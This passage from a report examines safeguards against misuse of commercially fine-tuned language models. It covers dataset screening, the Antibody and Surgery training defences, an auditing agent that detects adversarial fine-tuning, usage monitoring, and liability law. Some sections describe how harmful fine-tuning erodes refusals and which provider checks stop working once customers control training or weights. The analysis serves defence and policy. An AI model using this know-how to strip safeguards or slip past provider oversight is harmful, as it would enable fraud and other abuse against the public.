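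Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote on behalf of an organisation whose fine-tuning job failed because the training data included violent examples that its classifier needed. The organisation had permission to modify content filters, but that permission applied to deployed models and not to training data.

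Customers whose files are rejected often can't find out what to fix. OpenAI's support staff recommend screening data with its public Moderation API before uploading it, but the API doesn't give the same results as the fine-tuning filter. One customer in the political discourse thread removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API had flagged, and the file failed again. Another found that fine-tuning accepted some examples the API had rejected. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer checked every line and found almost nothing wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a dataset that worked with GPT-3.5 failed with every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model the customer tried. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, used the Moderation API to clean data for Microsoft's filter, but the data still failed.

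Nobody else has seen the data behind these complaints, and someone with a harmful dataset might write the same post. Customers whose jobs succeed have no reason to write, so the forums can't show how common wrongful rejection is. The blocked public benchmark is better evidence because anyone can read it.

Checking datasets is difficult partly because data about harm looks much like data that teaches it. For example, a moderation classifier learns from abusive comments paired with the answer "abusive". When the training loss counts only the answers, the model learns to write that label, not the abuse. A filter that scores each example as a block of text would treat these examples like ones in which the model writes the abuse. Judging each answer in light of its prompt would help moderators and researchers, who are often building tools against the behaviour the filter is meant to catch.

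### How many alerts are right

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 50 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 45 malicious jobs and 199 honest ones, for a total of 244 alerts. Only 18% of them are right. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where *b* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious jobs the filter catches, and *f* the share of honest jobs it wrongly flags. The table changes one number at a time.

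| Case | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Malicious jobs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 244 | 45 | 18% | 5 |
| Filter catches 98% | 248 | 49 | 20% | 1 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.2% | 65 | 45 | 69% | 5 |
| Only 10 jobs are malicious | 209 | 9 | 4% | 1 |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are correct, because honest jobs are so much more common than malicious ones, while catching more malicious jobs barely raises it. The real share of malicious jobs is unknown, but it could easily be lower than in this example, since none of the documented spam and fraud cases involves an offender known to have used a fine-tuning provider.

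If the provider blocks every flagged job automatically, it turns away more than four honest customers for each malicious one. Having staff review the alerts, at 20 minutes each, would take about 81 hours. That is manageable for a large company, but staff would read the text of 199 honest customers, some of whom chose the provider because it promised confidentiality.

### Controls during training

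A provider that runs the training can also change how the model learns so that harmful examples have less effect. This is useful even when customers are honest, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Two defences published in 2026 try to prevent that in different ways.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, assume that a customer's file mixes useful examples with harmful ones. Their first stage takes place once, before any customer arrives. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and also moves its weights to a region where small changes do little to make harmful answers more likely. The second aim means reducing this quantity:

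$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Here *θ* is the model's current weights, and *L*<sub>harm</sub> is the training loss on a collection of harmful answers, which is high when the model assigns those answers low probability. The second term is the lowest loss at any weights *φ* within a distance *ρ* of *θ*. If the harmful loss is 5 now and could drop to 3 within that distance, the difference is 2. Shrinking this difference keeps the first harmful examples in a customer's file from changing the model much. The provider also simulates a step of harmful training and trains the altered model to keep refusing.

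The second stage happens during each customer's job. For every example, the software compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a stock refusal, and turns the result into a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{P(\text{answer}_i\mid\text{prompt}_i)}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{prompt}_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weights in each batch add up to 1, and *τ* controls how much extra weight high scores get. In a batch of two examples with *τ* set to 1, if a letter about a late sofa scores 2 and instructions for writing malware score −3, the letter gets 99.3% of the weight, so the model hardly learns from the malware example. As training continues, the honest answers become more probable and the gap widens.

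Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with datasets in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. They then sent each model 699 harmful requests, and an automatic classifier counted the harmful answers.

| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7 | 93.6 |
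| Sorting news articles | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| School maths problems | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Following open-ended instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| Average | 33.6% | 7.0% | 62.6 | 63.5 |

The average is impressive, but the defence did worst on open-ended instructions, the task most like writing letters. An earlier defence, Lisa, did better on that task, with 11.4% harmful answers. The researchers trained for 100 passes on this task instead of 20 and did only one run, so longer training or chance may explain some of the difference.

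The weighting could also produce false positives. If a clinic or a moderator supplies legitimate examples that the model would tend to refuse, those examples will receive little weight. The model would then fail to learn part of the data, and the customer would see no error message.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, work on the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Surgery measures the average attention each head gives to the sink when the model processes harmful answers, and subtracts the same measure for refusals. The result for head *h* is its sink divergence, *d_h*. Training then minimises

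$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

where *L* is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, *H* is the set of heads, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Each step needs one batch from the customer and two from the provider, one of harmful answers and one of refusals. Only heads with a positive divergence add to the penalty, so training pushes them towards zero or below.

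Liu and colleagues chose this target because such heads became more common as they added harmful examples to the data. In one test, the number rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to half. Surgery lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points more on average than six earlier defences did, with similar accuracy on the customer's task.

The explanation is less convincing than the scores because an increase of 27 heads is small and the paper gives opposite results for a key experiment. In one passage, switching off the heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful, and in another it made the model more harmful.

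Both methods protect refusals, so they do little about text the original model would not have refused to write. Antibody, for example, would give full weight to a false payment reminder that looks like a real one.

### Testing the finished model

Microsoft tests a custom model by simulating conversations with it and scoring the answers in the same four categories it uses for data. If too many answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model and pays nothing for the training. OpenAI uses 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. The categories include hate, threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and two kinds of sensitive data. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed and recommends that customers also run their own tests.

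The "illicit" category is the closest of the 13 categories to fraud, but it covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. A model that politely asks people to pay invoices they don't owe gives no such advice, so it would probably pass unless the training had also weakened its refusals.

A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model in 47 minutes and immediately began the policy test. The test crashed, and after three attempts the whole job failed. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, another customer reported the same crash on three jobs. Withholding an untested model is the safe choice, but these customers lost their models because of a fault in OpenAI's software.

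The standard for passing can also seem to change. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis, using a dataset that had passed before and the same settings and seed, but this time it failed. A reply announced that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. That amounts to an admission that the fault was OpenAI's, although the reply didn't explain what had gone wrong.

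### Auditing agents

A fixed test uses much the same questions for every model, whatever the customer trained it on. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, instead had Claude Sonnet 4 examine each job, with access to the training file, the original model and the custom model. It could inspect individual examples, request a summary of the whole file, query both models and compare their answers. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to what it had found in the data. After about 20 steps, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

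The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight malicious custom models and five harmless ones. It audited each model 20 times with each of nine sets of tools. When the agent had all the tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an agent that could only run the standard requests flagged 19.4% of the audits of malicious models, and one that could only inspect the training data flagged 23.1%.

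Repeating the audit caught more malicious cases. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a final score, it flagged 49.4% of the malicious cases with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single agent with those tools flagged 5.6%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is the least certain figure. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The audits also covered only five harmless datasets, which can't represent everything that honest customers upload.

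Taken at face value, the rates would give about 28 correct alerts and 100 false ones in the example of 10,000 jobs. If the agent instead examined only the 244 jobs that the simpler filter had flagged, and the two made unrelated mistakes, about 25 correct alerts and 2 false ones would remain. Half of the malicious jobs would still get through. In practice, both might well flag an unusual but honest dataset, so there would be more false alerts than this estimate suggests.

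Some of the false alarms were harmless jobs that the agent scored highly after finding that the training had slightly weakened the model's refusals. Those scores are reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, because a weakened model is risky whatever the customer intended, but closing the customer's account on the same evidence would be unfair. Egler and colleagues describe their agent as a starting point that needs more work before providers rely on it.

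### Monitoring in use

A provider that hosts a custom model can continue checking after release. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to GPT-5. A customer with its own users can attach an anonymous identifier to each request so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It can't currently unblock an identifier, so a false alarm could block a person permanently.

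This procedure may not cover custom models. OpenAI's remaining customers can tune only models in the GPT-4.1 family, which is older than GPT-5. OpenAI also says it currently applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It evidently has other ways to find fraud, since it has closed the accounts of several scam networks.

Fraud is hard to detect by looking at one request at a time, as the dating-app case showed. To find a pattern across many conversations, a provider has to keep some record of what customers write.

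### AI Dungeon

Such monitoring went badly in AI Dungeon, a game that ran on an early custom model. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. In December 2019, Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the version that made the game popular. It ran on GPT-2, which he had fine-tuned on roughly 30 MB of interactive fiction from Choose Your Story, a site for amateur writers. In 2020, his company, Latitude, added a version built on a tuned GPT-3.

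In April 2021 OpenAI discovered that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were using it to write sexual scenes involving children, and told Latitude to act. Latitude introduced a filter without warning players. The filter flagged innocent phrases, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and Latitude said its staff might read private stories that had been flagged. Players had assumed nobody would read those stories, and many complained publicly or cancelled their subscriptions. At about the same time, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had let him read other people's adventures. Nearly a third of those he sampled contained sexually explicit words, so the filter had to distinguish sexual content involving children from a great deal of lawful adult fiction.

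Players later found sexual and violent scenes in the Choose Your Story text. The model could introduce such material unprompted, and some players complained of being banned for scenes it had started. GPT-3's original training may also have contributed. Still, checking 30 MB of stories before training would have been far easier than checking what players wrote afterwards, and it would not have invaded anyone's privacy.

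In August 2021 Latitude promised that its staff would stop reviewing unpublished single-player stories and that it would rely instead on automatic limits on what the model could write. By then a competitor, NovelAI, was offering encrypted stories and its own fine-tuned versions of open-weight models.

### Inspection against confidentiality

Business customers have the same objection as the players, with more money at stake. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their files. The firm will find that promise hard to keep if the provider stores and reads its prompts, even if the contract allows this.

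Anthropic decided in June 2026 to keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needs the data to detect attacks that "span multiple requests". Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. It tried to reassure customers by limiting human review to a small group of approved staff and recording every review in a log that reviewers can't alter, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026).

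OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, which the company was testing with early customers. Prompts and answers stay on computers the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, and if it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. The customer can investigate using its own records and can share them with OpenAI to appeal.

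Anthropic now plans a similar program, under which companies with zero-retention terms would keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks such a system is feasible and that the hard part is verifying its alerts. He also points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. In OpenAI's design, OpenAI keeps the alert while the evidence stays with the customer.

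That division suits an honest company with one dishonest employee, because the company will want to investigate. It works less well when the customer is the fraudster, because the customer then holds the evidence. OpenAI can still cut off access based on an alert. But if only a fifth of alerts are correct, as in the example above, a provider that can't read the text can't tell on its own which of five flagged customers is the fraudster.

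Private Safety Processing covers requests to a model, not training files. Fine-tuning normally requires the provider's machines to process the customer's text in readable form, so encryption with the customer's keys can protect a file in storage but not during training. Microsoft compromises by running its checks automatically in a private workspace, in the same region as the customer's other resources, and keeping only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidentiality well but leaves little to review when a customer believes the verdict is wrong.

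### Checks that disappear

Customers who want more privacy or control can write their own training program or export the model's weights, but some of the provider's checks then stop working.

| Check | Provider trains and hosts | Customer's own training program on the provider's machines | After the customer downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | At sign-up | At sign-up | Nothing new |
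| Dataset screening | Before training | Possible, but the data arrives during training | None for later datasets |
| Controls during training | Provider decides | Only those built into the platform's functions | None |
| Test of the finished model | Before release | Only if the provider adds one | None |
| Monitoring in use | Every request | While the provider hosts the model | None |

Antibody's second stage changes the weight of each example in the loss, but on a platform such as Tinker the customer chooses the loss, so the provider can't enforce this stage. The first stage would still apply if someone had already built it into the model's weights. A platform that offers other developers' open-weight models would have to prepare each one itself.

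A provider can still screen the data when training runs on its own machines, and Thinking Machines Lab seems to do some screening. But a platform that receives the data in small batches may have trained on thousands of examples before a pattern becomes visible.

Testing also shifts from the provider to the customer. In Fireworks AI's training documentation, the customer's own code samples answers from a saved model and scores them with a measure the customer chooses. This tests whether the model does its job. A safety test by the provider would have to be separate, and the natural time for it is just before the download, when the provider has its last chance to refuse. OpenAI already makes customers wait for such a test before they can use a model. A platform could do the same for downloads, though this would cause some delay and wrongly reject some models.

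## Who answers for a custom model under contract and law?

A provider's contract usually makes the customer pay if a custom model causes trouble, but the contract binds only those who agreed to it. A novelist whose books were in the dataset, or a pensioner who lost money to a message the model generated, can still sue the provider, and a regulator can act against it. It is hard to say when they would win. No court seems to have held a fine-tuning provider liable for what a customer's text model generated, and in the closest American case the regulator later withdrew its order.

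### One contract, clause by clause

Under Thinking Machines Lab's terms for its Tinker platform, last updated in January 2026, the customer guarantees that its fine-tuning will comply with the law, that it won't develop a model that violates anyone's rights, and that it has every licence and permission it needs for its datasets. The furniture retailer would break the contract by uploading emails it had no right to use, even if it believed it had that right.

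The company promises much less in return. It supplies the service "as is", gives no assurance that a model's output is free of infringement, and accepts no liability for the creation of a custom model.

The customer also gives the company an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. The customer must defend the company against claims and pay the company's damages, fines and legal fees if they relate to the customer's datasets, fine-tuning or use of a model's output. This applies even if the customer did nothing wrong. The company gives no indemnity to the customer.

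The terms cap each side's total liability at $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and rule out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. The customer's indemnity is exempt from both limits. Suppose the retailer spends $2,000 a year on Tinker. If a fault in the service ruined work that cost $80,000 to redo, the retailer could normally recover at most $2,000. But if a novelist sued Thinking Machines Lab over the retailer's dataset and the defence cost $300,000, the retailer would owe the whole amount.

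The limits also don't apply to gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law, or one party's infringement of the other's intellectual property. The exception for violations of law could matter a great deal, since a security failure that exposed the retailer's emails might break data protection law as well as the contract. But it adds less protection than it appears to, because California law governs the agreement, and the state's Civil Code already treats contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law as against public policy.

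Thinking Machines Lab may inspect customers' content but doesn't have to. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use breaks its rules or could expose anyone to liability. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses, so a customer suspended by mistake has to absorb them.

The acceptable use policy forbids fraud, impersonation, spam and uploads of health or financial information. It also forbids using the service for "any commercial solicitation purposes". Read literally, that would stop the retailer from training a model to write sales letters, which is probably one of the most common reasons to want one. Another term bars customers from presenting output as written by a human, so a reply sent automatically under an employee's name could be a breach.

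Large customers can negotiate different rules, because an enterprise agreement overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict. A hospital, for example, could negotiate permission to upload patients' notes. Outsiders can therefore read the published terms that apply to small customers, but they can't tell how much the company concedes to large ones.

Thinking Machines Lab's separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights of the company's own models, including modified versions and weights that customers have downloaded. It explicitly bans phishing, scams and spam. It doesn't cover other developers' models on Tinker, such as Qwen, which come with their own licences. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the ban is mostly useful to the company as grounds for a claim after someone else has discovered the fraud.

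### Copyright indemnities from Microsoft and AWS

Larger providers also give their customers some legal protection. Under the terms in force in 2025, Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI service against copyright claims over a model's output. The promise covered custom models if the customer had sufficient rights to the fine-tuning data. The customer also had to leave the content filters on and take the precautions listed in Microsoft's documentation.

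AWS made a similar promise for Amazon's own models, but it excluded claims that would not have arisen without the customer's fine-tuning.

| Provider | Copyright claims over output | Custom models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Customer protects the provider | No protection for the customer |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Provider defends the customer, on conditions | Protected if the customer had rights to its training data |
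| AWS (Amazon's own models) | Provider defends the customer, on conditions | Not protected if fine-tuning led to the claim |

The difference could decide who pays when a base model has memorised someone else's book. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a publisher trains a model only on text it owns, and the model then prints a page of another company's novel. The publisher would have a good argument for protection under Microsoft's wording, because it owned all the data it used. AWS could reply, with support from the study, that the original model would not have printed the page.

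Neither promise helps the marketing firm that trained on scraped articles without permission.

### People who never signed

The novelist did not agree to Thinking Machines Lab's $100 cap, mandatory private arbitration in San Francisco, or ban on class actions, so she can sue the company in court for her full losses. The company can then try to recover the money from the customer under the indemnity, but this works only if it can find the customer and the customer can pay. It won't recover the money from a fraudster who signed up under a false name. Indemnities therefore protect providers less well against deliberate crime than against mistakes by honest, solvent customers.

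People harmed by a custom model can't enforce the contract either. It states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries, so a fraud victim could not sue over a breach of its ban on scams. Only Thinking Machines Lab can enforce that ban, and it has no duty to look for breaches.

Under California law, a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when they do it. A provider that knowingly helped with a fraud could therefore lose its right to be repaid and still face the victims' claims.

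A new European Union product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew about the defect. A company can't exclude this liability by contract. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. This could include a customer that tunes an open-weight model and sells it.

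The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not money lost to a scam. It is therefore more relevant to a clinic whose custom model leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes than to anyone who received a false invoice.

### The one-third rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Here "model supplier" means the Act's provider, to avoid confusion with companies that run fine-tuning for others.

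According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model supplier must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes someone the supplier of a new model. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is computation, so a company becomes the supplier of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

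A common estimate of the computation needed to train all of a model's weights is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, counting repeats. The 6 covers about two arithmetic operations per weight to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰, which is nearly 17,000 times below the threshold.

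| | Operations | Equivalent in tokens for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion |
| Threshold: one third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Customer's fine-tuning job | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 300 million |

Because both calculations use the same number of weights, the rule amounts to comparing token counts. If the retailer's 40,000 emails and their replies average 500 tokens a pair, the retailer would have to train on them 250,000 times to reach 5 trillion tokens. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation per token, so reaching the threshold would take even more passes.

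If the customer doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the model in the example, this lowers the threshold by a factor of 63, to 79 billion tokens. No collection of business letters comes near that size, but a company that continues a model's training on a huge legal or scientific archive might reach it.

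The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether it has made a model dangerous. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, so it could treat a small but harmful change as significant. That seems unlikely, because the Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rule and presents this as a way to support innovation. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

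It is not always clear who has modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. If Google keeps the weights of a custom Gemini, Google may be the modifier, and its existing duties would then cover the result. On a platform such as Tinker, the customer designs the training and can often take the weights away, so the customer is more likely to be the modifier. Under the Act, a company that has a contractor develop a model and markets it under its own name can also be the supplier.

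A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

### Duties that remain in Europe

Even below the threshold, the retailer must comply with data protection and copyright law. The AI Act also regulates finished AI systems, whoever supplied the model inside them. A chatbot's users must be able to tell they are dealing with AI, and companies that supply text-generating systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the marking rule applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December.

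The strictest duties depend on what the system is for. The Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and access to essential services. A customer that builds a system for such a use, or adapts a general system for it, takes on the provider's duties, however little computation it used. If the retailer tuned a second model on 500 old hiring notes to rank job applicants, it would have to manage the system's risks, check that the training data was relevant and representative, keep records and arrange human oversight. A model that only tidies the wording of rejection letters, after a manager has decided whom to reject, would probably be exempt under the Act's exception for such limited tasks.

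The retailer would have some time to prepare. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It also simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The regulation banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting identifiable people without their consent, but the bans cover images, video and audio, not text.

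The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A customer that builds on one of these older models may therefore find no published summary of the model's training content.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and it covers much smaller training jobs than the EU's rule on modified models. *Civil Code section 3110* defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. Fine-tuning counts as training, and it is also a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs, as customers normally want it to.

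If the retailer puts its custom model on its website as a chatbot for Californian shoppers, it is probably a developer. If only its staff use the model to draft replies, it probably isn't, because the public receives the replies but can't use the system. Whether the provider is a developer is less certain. Its machines produce the weights, but the customer fits the definition better because it chooses the data and releases the product.

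California's Civil Code section 3111 lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The retailer could cover most of these topics in a paragraph stating that it used about 40,000 customer emails and staff replies from particular years, removed names and addresses, and bought no data. Since the law concerns data "used by the developer", the retailer apparently doesn't have to describe what the base-model developer used.

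Such a summary could help a magazine find out that a marketing firm had trained a model on its articles. But a high-level description such as "articles from gardening websites" might not identify the magazine, and if the firm uses the model only to write copy for clients, it may not have to publish a summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and that the law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

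xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the requirements are too vague, and that making it reveal its data sources would amount to taking its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the required disclosures are factual statements about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

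On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

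That is a fair question, because the law requires a summary "including, but not limited to" its twelve topics. A small business has more reason to worry about this vagueness than about its trade secrets, since it can hardly know how much detail is enough. The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments, if accepted on appeal, would also cast doubt on other AI transparency laws in California and New York, and perhaps on financial and environmental disclosure requirements.

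Congress could also override AB 2013. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also displace state AI laws. Either could affect AB 2013, depending on the final wording. Until Congress passes a law that overrides it, the duty to publish remains in force.

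### China's rules on training data

China regulates the training data itself, not just what companies disclose about it. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. The rules cover fine-tuning as well as original training. Companies must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also work to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse.

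A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 turned these principles into tests. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. People must then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished dataset and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Unacceptable content includes political material that the government bans, so the process also works as censorship. A national standard on the security of data used for original training and fine-tuning followed in November 2025.

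The rules treat the company offering the service as the producer of what the model writes, with a producer's responsibilities. They don't cover a tool that a company uses only internally, and California's law probably wouldn't either.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing service that once included a tool for writing reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing claims the user had never supplied, and Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

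The FTC had two theories. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Under this doctrine, a company that supplies the tools for a deception can break the law even if it never speaks to the victims. The second was that Rytr acted unfairly by offering a service that could write unlimited reviews without regard for accuracy, because the service would harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use.

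Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be equally liable under the first theory, and that banning a tool because someone might use it for fraud would turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers". Both commissioners also objected that the complaint did not show Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone.

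President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That July, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the FTC announced that it had voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. Reed Smith describes the announcement as a public step to carry out the White House's instruction.

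The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* did not abandon the doctrine. It recognised three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

In the FTC's view, Rytr fitted none of them. The company had not written deceptive marketing itself, and its tool had an honest use, since a real buyer could edit the draft into a true review. The complaint also did not allege that any of the reviews were false or had even been published. On the second theory, the FTC found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers and no proper weighing of harms against benefits.

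No court ruled on either theory, and the outcome changed with the agency's leadership, so neither decision is a firm guide to the law. The objection about missing evidence is still a good one. Thousands of reviews from one subscriber look suspicious, but the FTC could have checked whether they had appeared on a shopping site.

The comparison with pencils is much weaker because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, while Rytr's servers generated the reviews and recorded how many each customer had requested. Rytr could notice misuse more easily, whether or not the law required it to look.

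A fine-tuning provider may know even more, because it receives the training file. Suppose a customer uploads 2,000 five-star reviews from invented buyers of products that aren't on sale yet. It would be harder to argue that the resulting model has an honest use than that Rytr's general service does, and anyone who read the file would have reason to know what the customer planned.

### When knowledge makes a provider liable

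American law generally doesn't hold a supplier liable just because its customers did something wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by failing to remove the group's content, because the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A fine-tuning provider can make the same argument if it runs the same automated service for everyone, but not if its engineers choose the examples and polish the output for one client.

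The Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Subscribers to Cox, an internet provider, had shared music illegally. The Court held that knowing about customers' infringement is not enough to make a company liable for it. The company must have intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by supplying a service tailored to it. Unlike general internet access, a custom model is tailored to a particular dataset. A provider that advertised models "trained on your favourite living novelist" would probably face a greater risk of liability under this test than Cox did.

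Someone who makes an infringing copy can be liable without knowing that it infringes. This could include a provider, because its machines copy the dataset during training. The provider would argue that the customer made the copies by starting the job, an argument American courts have sometimes accepted for other automated services. The argument would be stronger for Tinker, where the customer writes the training program, than for a contractor.

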